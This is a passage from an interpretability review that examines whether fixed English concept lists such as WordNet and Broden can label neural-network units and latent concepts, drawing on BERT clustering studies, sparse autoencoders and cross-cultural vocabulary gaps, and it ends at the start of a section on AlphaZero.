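### Three kinds of unmatched group

Dalvi and colleagues describe three kinds of unmatched group, but don't report how many there were of each.

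Some groups combined several listed concepts. One contained verbs in different forms. No single tag, such as "past tense", covered 90 per cent of it, although "verb" would have covered all of it. Another mixed singular and plural nouns that WordNet divides between food and plants.

**Meaningful groups that no list covers.** One of these consisted of compound words, which people recognised easily but none of the lists included.

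People could find no relation between the words in the uninterpretable groups. Dalvi and colleagues add that BERT may have learned a relation that people cannot comprehend, so these groups may still have a pattern.

The combinations are probably common. When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of groups that matched a part of speech rose from 30 to 50 per cent, so a fifth of all the groups had failed to match only because the tags were too narrow.

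The 90 per cent rule makes such failures likely. Suppose a group contains 200 occurrences of fruit names, 110 listed under "food" and 90 under "plant". The group is 55 per cent food and 45 per cent plant, so it matches neither category, even though WordNet has an entry for fruit.

### Why WordNet matched so few groups

The BERT study compared its groupings with broad WordNet categories, such as "food", rather than with WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by largely the same team, uses WordNet labels of the same form, which it describes as 26 broad categories for nouns and a few for other words. Neither study therefore shows whether WordNet has an entry for ice hockey or sea animals.

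Broad categories do not always lower the match rate, because a group only has to fit inside a category to match it. A group of cheeses, for example, would easily match "food". A group fails to match when its members are split between two categories, as the fruits were. Adding all the synsets would solve this, but entries as general as "entity" contain nearly every noun, so they would match almost any group of nouns.

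The results also depend on which words are included. Dalvi and colleagues kept only words that appeared two to ten times, which probably left them with many names of people and places, most of which WordNet lacks. Sajjad and colleagues mainly used words that appeared at least ten times, and WordNet matched between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups, depending on the model. When they repeated the analysis with rarer words, the pattern of WordNet matches across layers changed slightly, which they attribute to the larger number of proper nouns.

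Their higher figures are also averages over all layers, whereas the 3.9 per cent is for BERT's last layer only. WordNet matches are most common in the early layers and become rarer after the middle ones. A word has the same WordNet categories in every sentence, while its representations in later layers depend more on context. The 3.9 per cent is therefore a low estimate even for these broad categories, though most groups would still have no WordNet match at 21 per cent.

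### Matches that hide a distinction

Some of the groups that did match got labels that were too broad. Dalvi and colleagues found two groups of decimal numbers, one for percentages and one for money, and both matched the part of speech "cardinal number". Someone relying on that label would expect "2.4" in the money group even when it stood for a percentage. This is like naming an image unit after the nearest available word, and the 90 per cent rule cannot detect the mistake.

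Another group put "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". A category for people would cover nearly all of these words but would not capture BERT's association of these roles with women. The sentences containing the words did not specify anyone's gender. One, for example, used "housekeeping" in praising welfare staff for finding errors in benefit payments. Dalvi and colleagues see such groups as a possible source of unfair predictions, but a researcher who counted only matches with WordNet could overlook this one.

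### Later results on other language models

Sajjad and colleagues repeated the grouping for every layer of seven models and counted the groups that matched at least one list. They then merged the narrow part-of-speech and semantic tags into broader ones and counted again.

| Model | Groups that match any list | With broader tags |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% |
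| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 81.0% |

The groups that people annotated came from cased BERT. If 87 per cent of its groups are meaningful and 61.5 per cent match a list with the broader tags, at least a quarter are meaningful but match no list. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different words and layers, but it is probably a better guide to how much existing lists miss than the 83 per cent that failed to match WordNet alone.

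A high match rate does not necessarily mean that a model's concepts resemble human ones. A group of words that share a sequence of letters is easy to match to a list, but few people would call it a concept. The two multilingual models have the highest match rates largely because they have many such groups. These models split words into small pieces, and words with a piece in common end up in the same group. Up to 48 per cent of groups matched a letter sequence, and one group in BERT consisted of words containing "ace".

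Combining tags matches more groups but describes each one less specifically. A single part-of-speech tag accounts for 13 per cent of cased BERT's groups, and combinations of up to three tags account for 38 per cent. One unmatched group contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with related meanings. A combination of tags can list the verb forms but not how their meanings are related. Sajjad and colleagues call groups like this novel concepts that need richer annotation.

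Another follow-up found that many groups fail to match even when the right labels are available. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) compares the last-layer groups of a BERT model further trained to assign part-of-speech tags with those same tags. A group counted as a match only if 95 per cent of it fit. With the original grouping method, 47.8 per cent of the groups matched. K-means, a faster method that assigns each occurrence to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, raised this to 60.2 per cent on the same data and to 68.3 per cent on nearly four times as much data.

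Nearly a third of the groups still did not match any label, even though the network was trained to produce these labels, so a gap in the vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause. The strict threshold and the grouping method are more likely causes, and they probably also explain some of the unmatched groups in models without such training.

Both grouping methods place every word occurrence in a group, whether or not it belongs to one. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) used a method that forms groups only where representations are densely packed and leaves the rest ungrouped. Across nine GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, a median of 45 per cent of tokens fell into a group. The share dropped from about 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in later ones. If BERT is similar, some of its uninterpretable groups may consist of word occurrences that don't belong in any group.

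Specht and colleagues also found that groups from different model families corresponded only weakly, while groups from Qwen models of different sizes matched well. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, give an example from two other models trained on the same data for the same task. For the same word, XLM-R's group was a large mixture of words about finance and economics, while RoBERTa's consisted mainly of units of measurement. Replacing WordNet with a list based on one network's groups could therefore lead to the same two errors when the list is applied to another network.

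*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that groups from a wide range of language models, including BERT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, broadly resemble human categories, agreeing with them significantly more often than chance. This is compatible with the BERT results, because a network can reproduce much of the way people sort words and still make other distinctions, such as between percentages and money.

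Yu and colleagues identified the group most relevant to a prediction and used it to alter the network's representation, which changed the prediction in up to 46 per cent of cases. At least some groups therefore capture information that the network uses and are not merely by-products of the method.

### Image units that respond to a change in detail

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of fifteen units in an early layer of the image network GoogLeNet that have a clear function but no everyday name. They respond when one side of a small region is finely detailed and the other is smooth or blurred. "Frequency" means how rapidly the brightness varies across the picture. The researchers found these units unexpectedly while going through the early layers systematically.

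The units activate on photographs of many different things, including a microphone's metal mesh against a blurred background, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, and an MP3 player whose brushed metal meets its shiny screen. Someone who saw only a few of these pictures might call the units polysemantic.

To test their description, the researchers generated varied images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and the contrast in detail appeared in all of them. They also drew patterns with fine stripes on one side and broad stripes on the other, then varied the angle and the difference in stripe width. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

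The connections between layers supported the same description. Units in the previous layer fall into two sets, one responding to fine detail and the other to coarse detail. One set excites a high-low frequency detector on one side, and the other set excites it on the other side. This evidence is much stronger than a theme spotted in a unit's top images because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of pictures.

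The nearest ordinary word is probably "boundary", but that label would be wrong because the units also respond to changes in detail within a single object. They do contribute to boundary detection, since eight of the twenty units most strongly connected to them in the next layer help detect boundaries of some kind. Photographers call the look of an out-of-focus area "bokeh", but that word describes only the blurred side.

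No Broden label or combination of labels can express a change in detail. Network dissection would therefore probably leave these units unmatched, or name them after a texture that often appears on the detailed side. Either result would be due to the limits of the label list, because the units have a consistent function that people can describe in a sentence.

The researchers also found individual units like these in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network, and possible examples in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The study cannot show how common unnamed concepts are, because researchers are more likely to write about units they understand.

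### Learned features and ImageNet's categories

A sparse autoencoder can also find groupings in an image model without a concept list. Zhang and colleagues trained several on the activations of DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels, using pictures from ten ImageNet categories. They then used the F1 score to measure how well the inputs that activated a feature matched each category. The score is 1 if a feature is active for every example of a category and for nothing else, and it falls when the feature misses examples or includes others.

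For "tench", a freshwater fish, the best single feature in one autoencoder scored 0.446. Counting only the pictures that activated all of the top five features raised the score to 0.768. Each feature alone covered something broader than tench or cut across the category. Combining features from autoencoders trained without pictures of tench also detected tench partially.

When a feature fits no ImageNet category, the cause may be the autoencoder's design rather than the image model. Zhang and colleagues also tried autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. They tested fifteen concepts, ten from the pictures and five from the star ratings of written reviews, and for twelve of them, a single feature from these autoencoders scored best.

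### Names written by language models

Researchers increasingly ask a language model to name groups and features instead of choosing names from a fixed list. The names are still usually short English phrases. Specht and colleagues, for example, had a language model name each group in two to six words. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), many studies still take the concepts they treat as correct from predefined sets, such as Wikipedia's classes. Researchers may therefore still use a fixed list to test a method that writes names freely.

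Language models can name some groups that people could not. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) gave ChatGPT the groups from the BERT study and report that it correctly labelled most of those that people had called uninterpretable. These groups had patterns that could be described in English, but the annotators had missed them, perhaps because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

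Overall, 90.7 per cent of ChatGPT's labels were acceptable, but about a quarter of those were imprecise, so only about two-thirds of all the labels were both acceptable and precise. An imprecise label can hide a distinction, as "cardinal number" did for the percentages and sums of money.

Results for other material are mixed. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), senior computer science students labelled 500 groups from models of programming code. A language model's labels for the same groups were often more consistent and expressive than the students'. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain how a group related to a particular prediction, and most evaluators said the explanations neither helped nor hindered them. When the prediction was wrong, ChatGPT's response was mostly that there was no relationship.

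More seriously, a description can pass a test and still be wrong about much of what activates a feature. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, using nearly 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they found the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. The tokens that activated the feature closely matched those beginning with the letter in only 5 per cent of cases.

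The feature for "b", for instance, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that such features track something like "the letter near the start", which is close to the expected concept but not the same. A rule describing the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

A gap of that size can arise simply because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 200 of 8,000 tokens. A rule correctly identifies 180 of the 200, and wrongly includes 3.5 per cent of the others. On a test with 200 active and 200 inactive tokens, it makes 7 false predictions, and its F1 score is

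2 × 180 / (2 × 180 + 20 + 7) = 0.93

On the whole vocabulary there are 7,800 inactive tokens, so the same rule makes 273 false predictions and scores

2 × 180 / (2 × 180 + 20 + 273) = 0.55

Most of the tokens the rule picks out would then not activate the feature. Zhang and colleagues do not say that this explains their result, but the same arithmetic applies to any test that uses similar numbers of active and inactive examples. Researchers should therefore check a feature's name against everything the feature might respond to.

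Features also relate to one another differently from the entries in a hierarchy like WordNet's. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of features in which the more general one covered most of the narrower one's tokens. Of the sufficiently specific pairs, 70 per cent formed a sensible hierarchy, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. Starting from human categories worked less well. For example, the days of the week had their own features, but these mostly fell outside the feature for "time".

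Some pairs of features picked out a concept that neither captured alone. In one pair, one feature was active on forms of "add" and the other on verbs about sorting. The tokens that activated both were about adding, inserting and deleting, and a simple rule described this overlap with an F1 score of 0.94. The researchers found no meaning in other overlaps, even when the two features were often active together. A method that names features one at a time would miss the editing concept, although ordinary English words describe it well.

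## Evidence from other languages and cultures

A list of English names may lack a concept that speakers of another language have an everyday word for. Researchers have measured how many such concepts WordNet lacks, but they have hardly begun to study whether neural networks have units that represent them.

### Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages

In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (2021), Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues let native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish choose the concepts for MaRVL, a collection of labelled photographs. The team took 18 broad subjects, such as musical instruments, from a dictionary project that compares languages around the world. For each language, five speakers proposed five to ten concepts per subject. The concepts had to be specific to the speakers' culture but common within it, and ideally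 physical things. The team kept the five most popular concepts in each subject, or more if there was a tie, but only those named by at least two speakers.

Of the 454 concepts that passed this vote, 21.1 per cent were not in WordNet. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Language | Concepts chosen | Not in WordNet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 86 | 26 | 30.2% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 94 | 26 | 27.7% |
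| Turkish | 90 | 19 | 21.1% |
| Indonesian | 96 | 18 | 18.8% |
| Swahili | 88 | 7 | 8.0% |
| All five | 454 | 96 | 21.1% |

The missing concepts include Turkish oil wrestling, the dosa (a thin South Indian pancake) and the siheyuan, a Chinese house built around a courtyard.

The table does not show how much everyday Tamil or Turkish vocabulary is missing from WordNet, because the speakers had to name things specific to their culture. If they had listed common objects, they would presumably have named more things that WordNet includes, such as doors and cups. The study also had no English-speaking group for comparison. Much of WordNet's vocabulary is decades old, so English speakers given the same task might have named some missing concepts too. "Dosa" appears on menus throughout the English-speaking world, so its absence is a gap in WordNet more than in English.

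For interpretability, though, 21.1 per cent may be too low, because researchers seldom use all of WordNet as a concept list. Broden's 1,197 concepts almost certainly leave out many of the 358 that WordNet has.

Some of the matches may also be loose. Liu and colleagues translate the Swahili *leso* as "handkerchief", yet one of their captions describes people wearing *leso*. If a network had a unit for these cloths and it was labeled "handkerchief", an English reader would expect something that fits in a pocket.

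### ImageNet's categories in other languages

To see how widely people know ImageNet's categories, Liu and colleagues matched the 1,000 contest categories to Wikipedia pages by hand and counted the languages in which each page exists. Most categories had pages in 30 or fewer languages, mostly from Europe and Asia. MaRVL's concepts tended to have pages in more languages, even though the speakers who chose them had picked them as specific to their own cultures. Liu and colleagues suggest that neighbouring cultures share many of these concepts.

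Wikipedia is a rough measure, because a language can have a word for something its Wikipedia has no article on. The comparison also favours MaRVL, because speakers normally submitted each of its concepts as a link to a Wikipedia page.

ImageNet's categories probably transfer poorly to other languages and cultures in part because they are so narrow. For 447 of them, earlier researchers had recorded what people called the objects in the pictures. ImageNet's labels averaged 10.61 links below the top of WordNet's hierarchy, while the names people used averaged 8.92. The difference of about 1.7 links is slightly less than the distance from "husky" to "dog".

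Replacing the labels with everyday English names would make the list less technical but not necessarily less tied to English. English speakers who saw a koto, a Japanese stringed instrument, called it an "instrument", although WordNet has an entry for "koto".

Translating the list doesn't solve the problem either. *Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) draws names for the 1,000 categories in 100 languages from BabelNet, a multilingual database linked to WordNet. It found names for 885 categories in Chinese, 738 in German, 342 in Hindi, 97 in Sinhala and 35 in Xhosa. These figures don't measure how many of the concepts each language can name, since BabelNet is incomplete and the researchers discarded machine translations and any word spelled as in English. They acknowledge that the categories "tend to be Anglocentric" because of WordNet, and that their collection does not test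 concepts specific to other cultures.

Translating every name in Broden into Tamil would leave the same units unmatched in network dissection, because the scores depend only on the labelled pixels.

### Wordnets that start from English

Dozens of languages now have their own wordnets. Liu and colleagues decided against drawing alternative lists from them because many are translations from English and so lack culture-specific concepts.

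*Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (Hauer and Kondrak, 2020) describes two ways to build a multilingual wordnet. In the *merge* model, each language gets its own wordnet, and the entries are linked afterwards. In the *expand* model, researchers start with an existing wordnet, usually Princeton's, and attach words from other languages to its synsets. The expand model has no procedure for adding synsets, so Hauer and Kondrak conclude that databases such as BabelNet contain only the concepts "created for English".

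According to *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022), Hindi has no equivalent of "cousin", but it has a term for the son of one's father's brother. If a database attaches that term to "cousin" as the nearest match, it loses the distinction that Hindi makes, and the nearest-label error becomes part of the concept list itself.

Some databases record such mismatches. MultiWordNet marks about 1,000 gaps in Italian and 300 in Hebrew, but these presumably show where an English concept has no Italian or Hebrew word, not the reverse. The Universal Knowledge Core, which *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (2024) describes, has a shared set of concepts but also allows concepts specific to one language, such as an Arabic term for beef from a cow slaughtered in the Islamic way. A photograph of the meat would not show how the cow was slaughtered, so not every concept missing from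 English is a plausible candidate for a unit in an image network.

### How differently languages divide things up

Colour is the best-studied example, and it is directly relevant to Broden, which uses eleven English colour names. In the World Color Survey, researchers asked speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies to name 330 coloured chips. Most of these languages have between two and six colour terms, according to *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*. Other languages make distinctions that English does not. Italian, for instance, divides blue into *azzurro* and *blu*, as *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* notes.

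A boundary of this kind can decide whether a unit gets a name. Suppose blue covers 14 per cent of the pixels in a probe dataset, which an Italian speaker would divide into 9 per cent *azzurro* and 5 per cent *blu*. A unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, all of them *azzurro*. Its two possible scores are

blue: 0.5 / 14 = 0.036  and  *azzurro*: 0.5 / 9 = 0.056

The unit scores below the 0.04 threshold with English names and goes unmatched, but with Italian names it counts as an *azzurro* detector. The improvement comes from the Italian boundary and not just from having smaller categories, since randomly splitting the blue pixels in half would give the unit a score of only about 0.03 for each half.

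Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) report in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, gave no name to the colour of many of the tiles they were shown and agreed little on what to call the colours of most of them. A list of Hadza colour terms could therefore leave more colour units unmatched than an English list.

Names for household objects vary as well. In a 1999 study, Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Mandarin and Spanish to name 60 common containers, such as bottles and jars, and to sort them by similarity. The three groups sorted the containers in much the same way, but their names divided them up quite differently. People can evidently see a grouping that their language doesn't name. If a network grouped containers by how similar they look, its groups might not match the names in any of the three languages.

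Plant names differ between cultures mainly in how specific they are. Liu and colleagues summarise research showing that Tzeltal Mayans in Mexico use a more specific noun for the same vine than American undergraduates do. Within one culture, people who are familiar with a subject also tend to use more specific names, so the difference is partly due to how well people know plants. A list that covers several levels of WordNet's hierarchy can accommodate such differences if it includes the right plants.

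### What languages have in common

Speakers of different languages do not divide the world arbitrarily. In the 1960s, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour terms in 20 languages and found that the boundaries tend to fall in roughly the same places, although the number of terms varies. Researchers have argued about this ever since, but *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* reports that statistical analyses of the World Color Survey support some universal limits. Lindsey and colleagues found early forms of the same categories even among the Hadza when they looked at the pattern of answers across the whole community.

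People can tell colours apart without having separate words for them. Speakers of a language with one word for blue and green can still distinguish the two, although *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports that having two words exaggerates how different the colours seem.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch offered a reason why languages might agree about objects. She argued that attributes occur in clusters. An animal with feathers usually has wings and a beak, for example, while an animal with fur seldom does. Basic categories such as "bird" follow these clusters. The argument also applies to image networks, because the same attributes occur together in photographs whatever language the photographer speaks. A network could develop a bird detector for the same reason that many languages have a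 word for birds.

Berlin made the related argument that people in traditional societies name many of the same groups of plants and animals because these groups look plainly distinct in nature. But his work also shows that cultures differ in which level they find most natural to name, which is why Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence of variation. Broader groups are more contentious. Cecil Brown compared life-form terms, such as "tree" and "bird", in many languages. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* recounts his critics' reply that the idea of a life form doesn't carry over from one language to another and omits broad categories with ecological or economic importance.

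Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015) made a larger comparison of which meanings share a word in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*. They looked up the words for 22 basic meanings, such as sun, water and stone, in 81 languages, then translated each word back to find its other meanings. In Lakhota, a language of North America, one word covers the sun, the moon and a month. The researchers treat two meanings as close if many languages use one word for both.

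The meanings formed three main clusters, one about water, one about stone and mountains, and a looser one linking earth and sky. To test whether culture or environment shaped these clusters, the researchers split the languages by region, climate and literary tradition, and drew a tree of related meanings for each group. The trees resembled one another far more than shuffled trees did, and the differences were no larger than expected from random samples of languages.

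This is good evidence that people in very different places find the same meanings similar, but it does not show that their languages divide those meanings into words in the same way. The method depends on differences in that division, since a meaning that has its own word in every language provides no evidence of similarity. Suppose a unit responds to a bright disc in the sky, by day or by night. Judged against an English list, it would seem to mix two concepts, "sun" and "moon", but Lakhota has one word that covers both.

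The sample also favours agreement between languages. Youn and colleagues picked their 22 meanings from a standard list of concepts that most languages have words for, and relied on dictionaries that translate into major European languages. Their results provide little evidence about things that only some cultures have, such as the dosa.

### One list for every language

If existing lists are too English, researchers could try to combine the concepts of all languages. Hauer and Kondrak argue that such a list is possible in principle. Words from different languages express the same concept if they are translations of each other in some context. They treat translation and synonymy as one relation, sameness of meaning, and show that every sense of every word then belongs to exactly one concept. A language with no word for a concept has a gap there.

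When languages divide meanings differently, a list of concepts that covers them all needs finer distinctions. In one example, a language has one word for a father's brother and a second word for both a mother's brother and an aunt's husband. Another language has one word for either parent's brother and a second word for an aunt's husband. The combined list needs separate entries for all three relatives.

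Researchers tested the theory on an English text and its Italian translation, using 91,438 pairs of matching word senses. Only 18 pairs seemed to contradict it, and they attributed all of these to omissions or mistakes in the data. This is a weak test of universality, because English and Italian are related languages and the wordnet used in the test grew out of an English hierarchy.

*Language Diversity* (2022) takes the opposite view, that an exhaustive model of meaning across languages is ultimately impossible because researchers only partly understand how individual languages organise concepts. It gives the example of Kannada, a language of southern India with names for a set of rice dishes that no one has yet fitted into the shared hierarchy.

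A combined list would help with siheyuan and oil wrestling, but it would have other drawbacks for naming units. Hauer and Kondrak think their argument also applies to colours. If so, the Italian distinction would split the single entry for "blue" into two narrower ones, and a unit that responded equally to all blues would lose its exact match. The list would also contain only concepts that have a word in at least one language, so it would probably still lack the contrast between fine and coarse detail that high-low frequency detectors respond to, and the patch of background between an animal's legs.

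### From a missing word to a missed unit

None of this shows that an interpretability method has overlooked anything in a network. Leaving "siheyuan" off a concept list matters only if the network has a unit that detects siheyuan. A classifier trained on ImageNet was not trained to recognise them, and its training images may include few of them.

A network might not distinguish dosas from other food, in which case the list has missed nothing. It might have a unit for thin, round, browned food of any origin, for which "pancake" would be slightly too narrow. Or it might have a unit that responds to dosas and not to other pancakes. The missing word causes a clear error only in this last case, and the method would probably label the unit a pancake detector instead of reporting that it matched no concept.

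Some evidence suggests that networks trained on English collections handle these concepts poorly. Liu and colleagues tested models that judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of pictures, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. The models scored about 73 per cent on an English collection. They scored about 10 percentage points lower on the Mandarin part of MaRVL, even after people had translated the sentences into English. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the unfamiliar concepts. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, also found that such models do better on Western pictures than on East Asian ones, partly because their training text is mostly English.

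Poor performance makes dedicated units less likely but does not rule them out, because a model could recognise a siheyuan and still misjudge a complicated sentence about two of them.

Liu and colleagues also ran pictures through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and plotted them on a map that places pictures with similar activations close together. The English collection generally formed clearer clusters than the Chinese one, and many of its clusters were breeds of dog. One would expect this if the network had learned ImageNet's distinctions and lacked many of those that matter in the Chinese pictures. But the map combines all of the network's features, so it could easily fail to show a few units that detect Chinese objects.

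### The closest existing studies

A direct test would use the same pictures to match one network's units against lists drawn up by native speakers of several languages. Nobody appears to have published one. Even research on concepts beyond a model's own vocabulary can rely on English. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) looked for such concepts in a model of how infants learn, and named the model's neurons from a list that included the 30,000 most common English words.

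The nearest substitute compares words inside language models. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied Korean and English emotion adjectives, including 19 Korean and 27 English ones with no single-word equivalent in the other language. They recorded how models trained on both languages represent each adjective in a sentence meaning "I am …", then measured its distance to the nearest word in the other language. They tested many combinations of models, layers and mathematical transformations. Words without an equivalent were farther from their nearest neighbour than words with one in 94 per cent of the combinations for Korean and 97 per cent for English.

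Jung and colleagues' result shows that a model can represent a Korean emotion word without simply treating it as the nearest English one. But they gave the models the word itself, so the result doesn't show that a model has a unit for the emotion, or that such a unit would respond to an English story that describes the feeling without naming it.

Other studies have found units that respond to particular languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, examined about two million sparse-autoencoder features from a small Llama model, using text in 15 languages, and found 540 that were specific to one language. Each had to be active on more than 10 per cent of the words or word pieces in that language and in at least 98 per cent of the example texts. A feature for oil wrestling would not qualify, because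 hardly any text mentions it. The 540 features mostly track the use of a language, and their number does not measure how many culture-specific concepts the model has.

Some units respond to a concept across languages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron that is active on the German *kalter* and the Spanish *fria* in descriptions of cold conditions. The English word "cold" would describe this neuron well, so an English list is adequate here.

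Researchers have also looked inside networks for representations of particular cultures. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons tied to particular cultures that are largely separate from those tied to languages, and *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) finds directions for individual countries in an image generator. Both papers start with a set of cultures or countries and look for the matching parts of the network. This method can show that a network distinguishes Turkish material from Chinese, but not that it has a unit for any particular thing that Turkish speakers name.

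MaRVL would be a reasonable starting point for the missing test. It has 5,464 photographs, about a dozen per concept, and CLIP-Dissect could use them without outlines. But a list in Tamil or Swahili would bring a new problem, because CLIP models work much better in some languages than in others. One multilingual model that Geigle and colleagues tested correctly identified 77 per cent of ImageNet's pictures from English names. It averaged 52 per cent in the 16 languages with the most translated names and 14 per cent in the 17 with the fewest, even though it had far fewer names to choose from in those 17. If a Swahili list produced worse labels than an English one, the cause could be CLIP rather than the list.

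Researchers could avoid this by using the photographs without the names. They could check whether any unit responds to MaRVL's dosas but not to pancakes and crêpes photographed in similar settings. They would also need a list drawn up by English speakers using the same procedure, to test whether they find more unmatched or mislabelled units with the Tamil concepts than with an equal number of new English ones.

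## Arguments over whether existing words are enough

Researchers who agree that concept lists have gaps disagree about what to do about them. Some would keep a fixed list because it makes results comparable and limits the analyst's discretion. Others expect the gaps to shrink as networks improve and come to share human categories, while others think longer descriptions can fill them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines have concepts that people lack, and that researchers will have to coin words for these concepts.

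### In favour of a fixed list

Bau and colleagues could rank ResNet above AlexNet for interpretability only because they scored every unit against the same concepts with the same threshold. If each research group wrote its own descriptions, a network might look more interpretable simply because its descriptions were vaguer.

A list also limits an analyst's freedom to make up a label after seeing the results. Someone who writes their own phrase to describe fifteen pictures can nearly always find something the pictures share, and may forget the phrases they tried and dropped. Medical researchers guard against a similar temptation by declaring, before a trial begins, which outcome they will measure.

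A fixed list of concepts can still produce wrong labels, such as "bullring", and testing descriptions on new inputs guards against invented ones at least as well. The main remaining reason to keep a fixed list is that it lets researchers compare networks. This is a good reason when the networks had similar training, because a list favours networks trained on its own categories.

Hewitt and colleagues worry about the same bias but draw the opposite conclusion. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think the familiar word leads people to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment. They would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from the human idea in ways nobody has yet worked out.

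### The diagram of human and machine concepts

Their argument starts from a diagram of two overlapping circles, which Kim first drew in 2022. One circle, *H*, contains the concepts people have, and the other, *M*, contains the concepts machines have. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, contains shared concepts, *H* − *M* contains those only people have, and *M* − *H* contains those only machines have. Hewitt and colleagues assume that the two sets differ, and expect that even the shared concepts would differ on close inspection.

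The diagram does not distinguish between concepts missing from a list and concepts people lack. Shop windows, vertical rails and the grass near an animal are all missing from Broden, but people understand them immediately, so they belong in the overlap between human and machine concepts. Most of the gaps researchers have found are of this kind, so they give little support to the idea that machines have concepts people don't.

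Hewitt and colleagues want new words that are neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys almost nothing. Their examples of suitable words are recent coinages such as "doomscroll", and words such as the Dutch *gezelligheid*, roughly a warm and sociable cosiness, which English speakers can understand but need a phrase to express.

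### Whether networks and people will converge

If networks and people sort the world in the same way, existing words may be enough to describe what networks learn. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the structure of the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so most capable learners, human or artificial, will discover the same ones. The *Platonic representation hypothesis* is that networks with different designs and training data represent the world more and more alike as they improve. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of their field.

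Chess provides good evidence for convergence. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Without using labels, they also found several factors in the activations that people could interpret. Since AlphaZero wasn't trained to play or think like a person, the game itself must have favoured these concepts.

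Hewitt and colleagues accept that the overlap between human and machine concepts has grown but don't expect the gap to close. They point to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mean nothing to a person but alter a network's answer. They also expect the gap to widen as machines learn to do things people don't yet know how to do.

Neither adversarial examples nor better-than-human performance settles whether existing words are enough. An adversarial example shows that a network behaves differently from a person, but the cause could be an error rather than an unfamiliar concept. Better performance can come from calculation alone. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept lay behind AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but they say nobody yet understands what it was.

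A simpler objection is that networks could converge on similar representations that don't match English words. High-low frequency detectors, for example, appear in several image networks but have no everyday name. Even if the Platonic representation hypothesis is right, a list of English nouns could still lack names for the same units in every network.

### Whether a longer phrase is enough

Perhaps people need better descriptions, not new words. A phrase such as "grass near an animal" is clear enough. On this view, researchers should improve methods for translating a network's concepts into ordinary language rather than worry about single-word labels.

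Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one", but they object that long descriptions are awkward to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant each time and could not form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

That is a reasonable case for coining names, but it doesn't show that English can't express what a network has learned. The researchers who discovered high-low frequency detectors explained them in a sentence and then named them using existing words. Hewitt and colleagues define new words broadly enough that they might count this as an example of their proposal. A sentence works as well as a single word for deciding whether an unmatched unit is really uninterpretable.

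The longer-phrase view works less well for a concept that nobody understands yet, because nobody can write the phrase. The best evidence that such concepts exist also comes from AlphaZero.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

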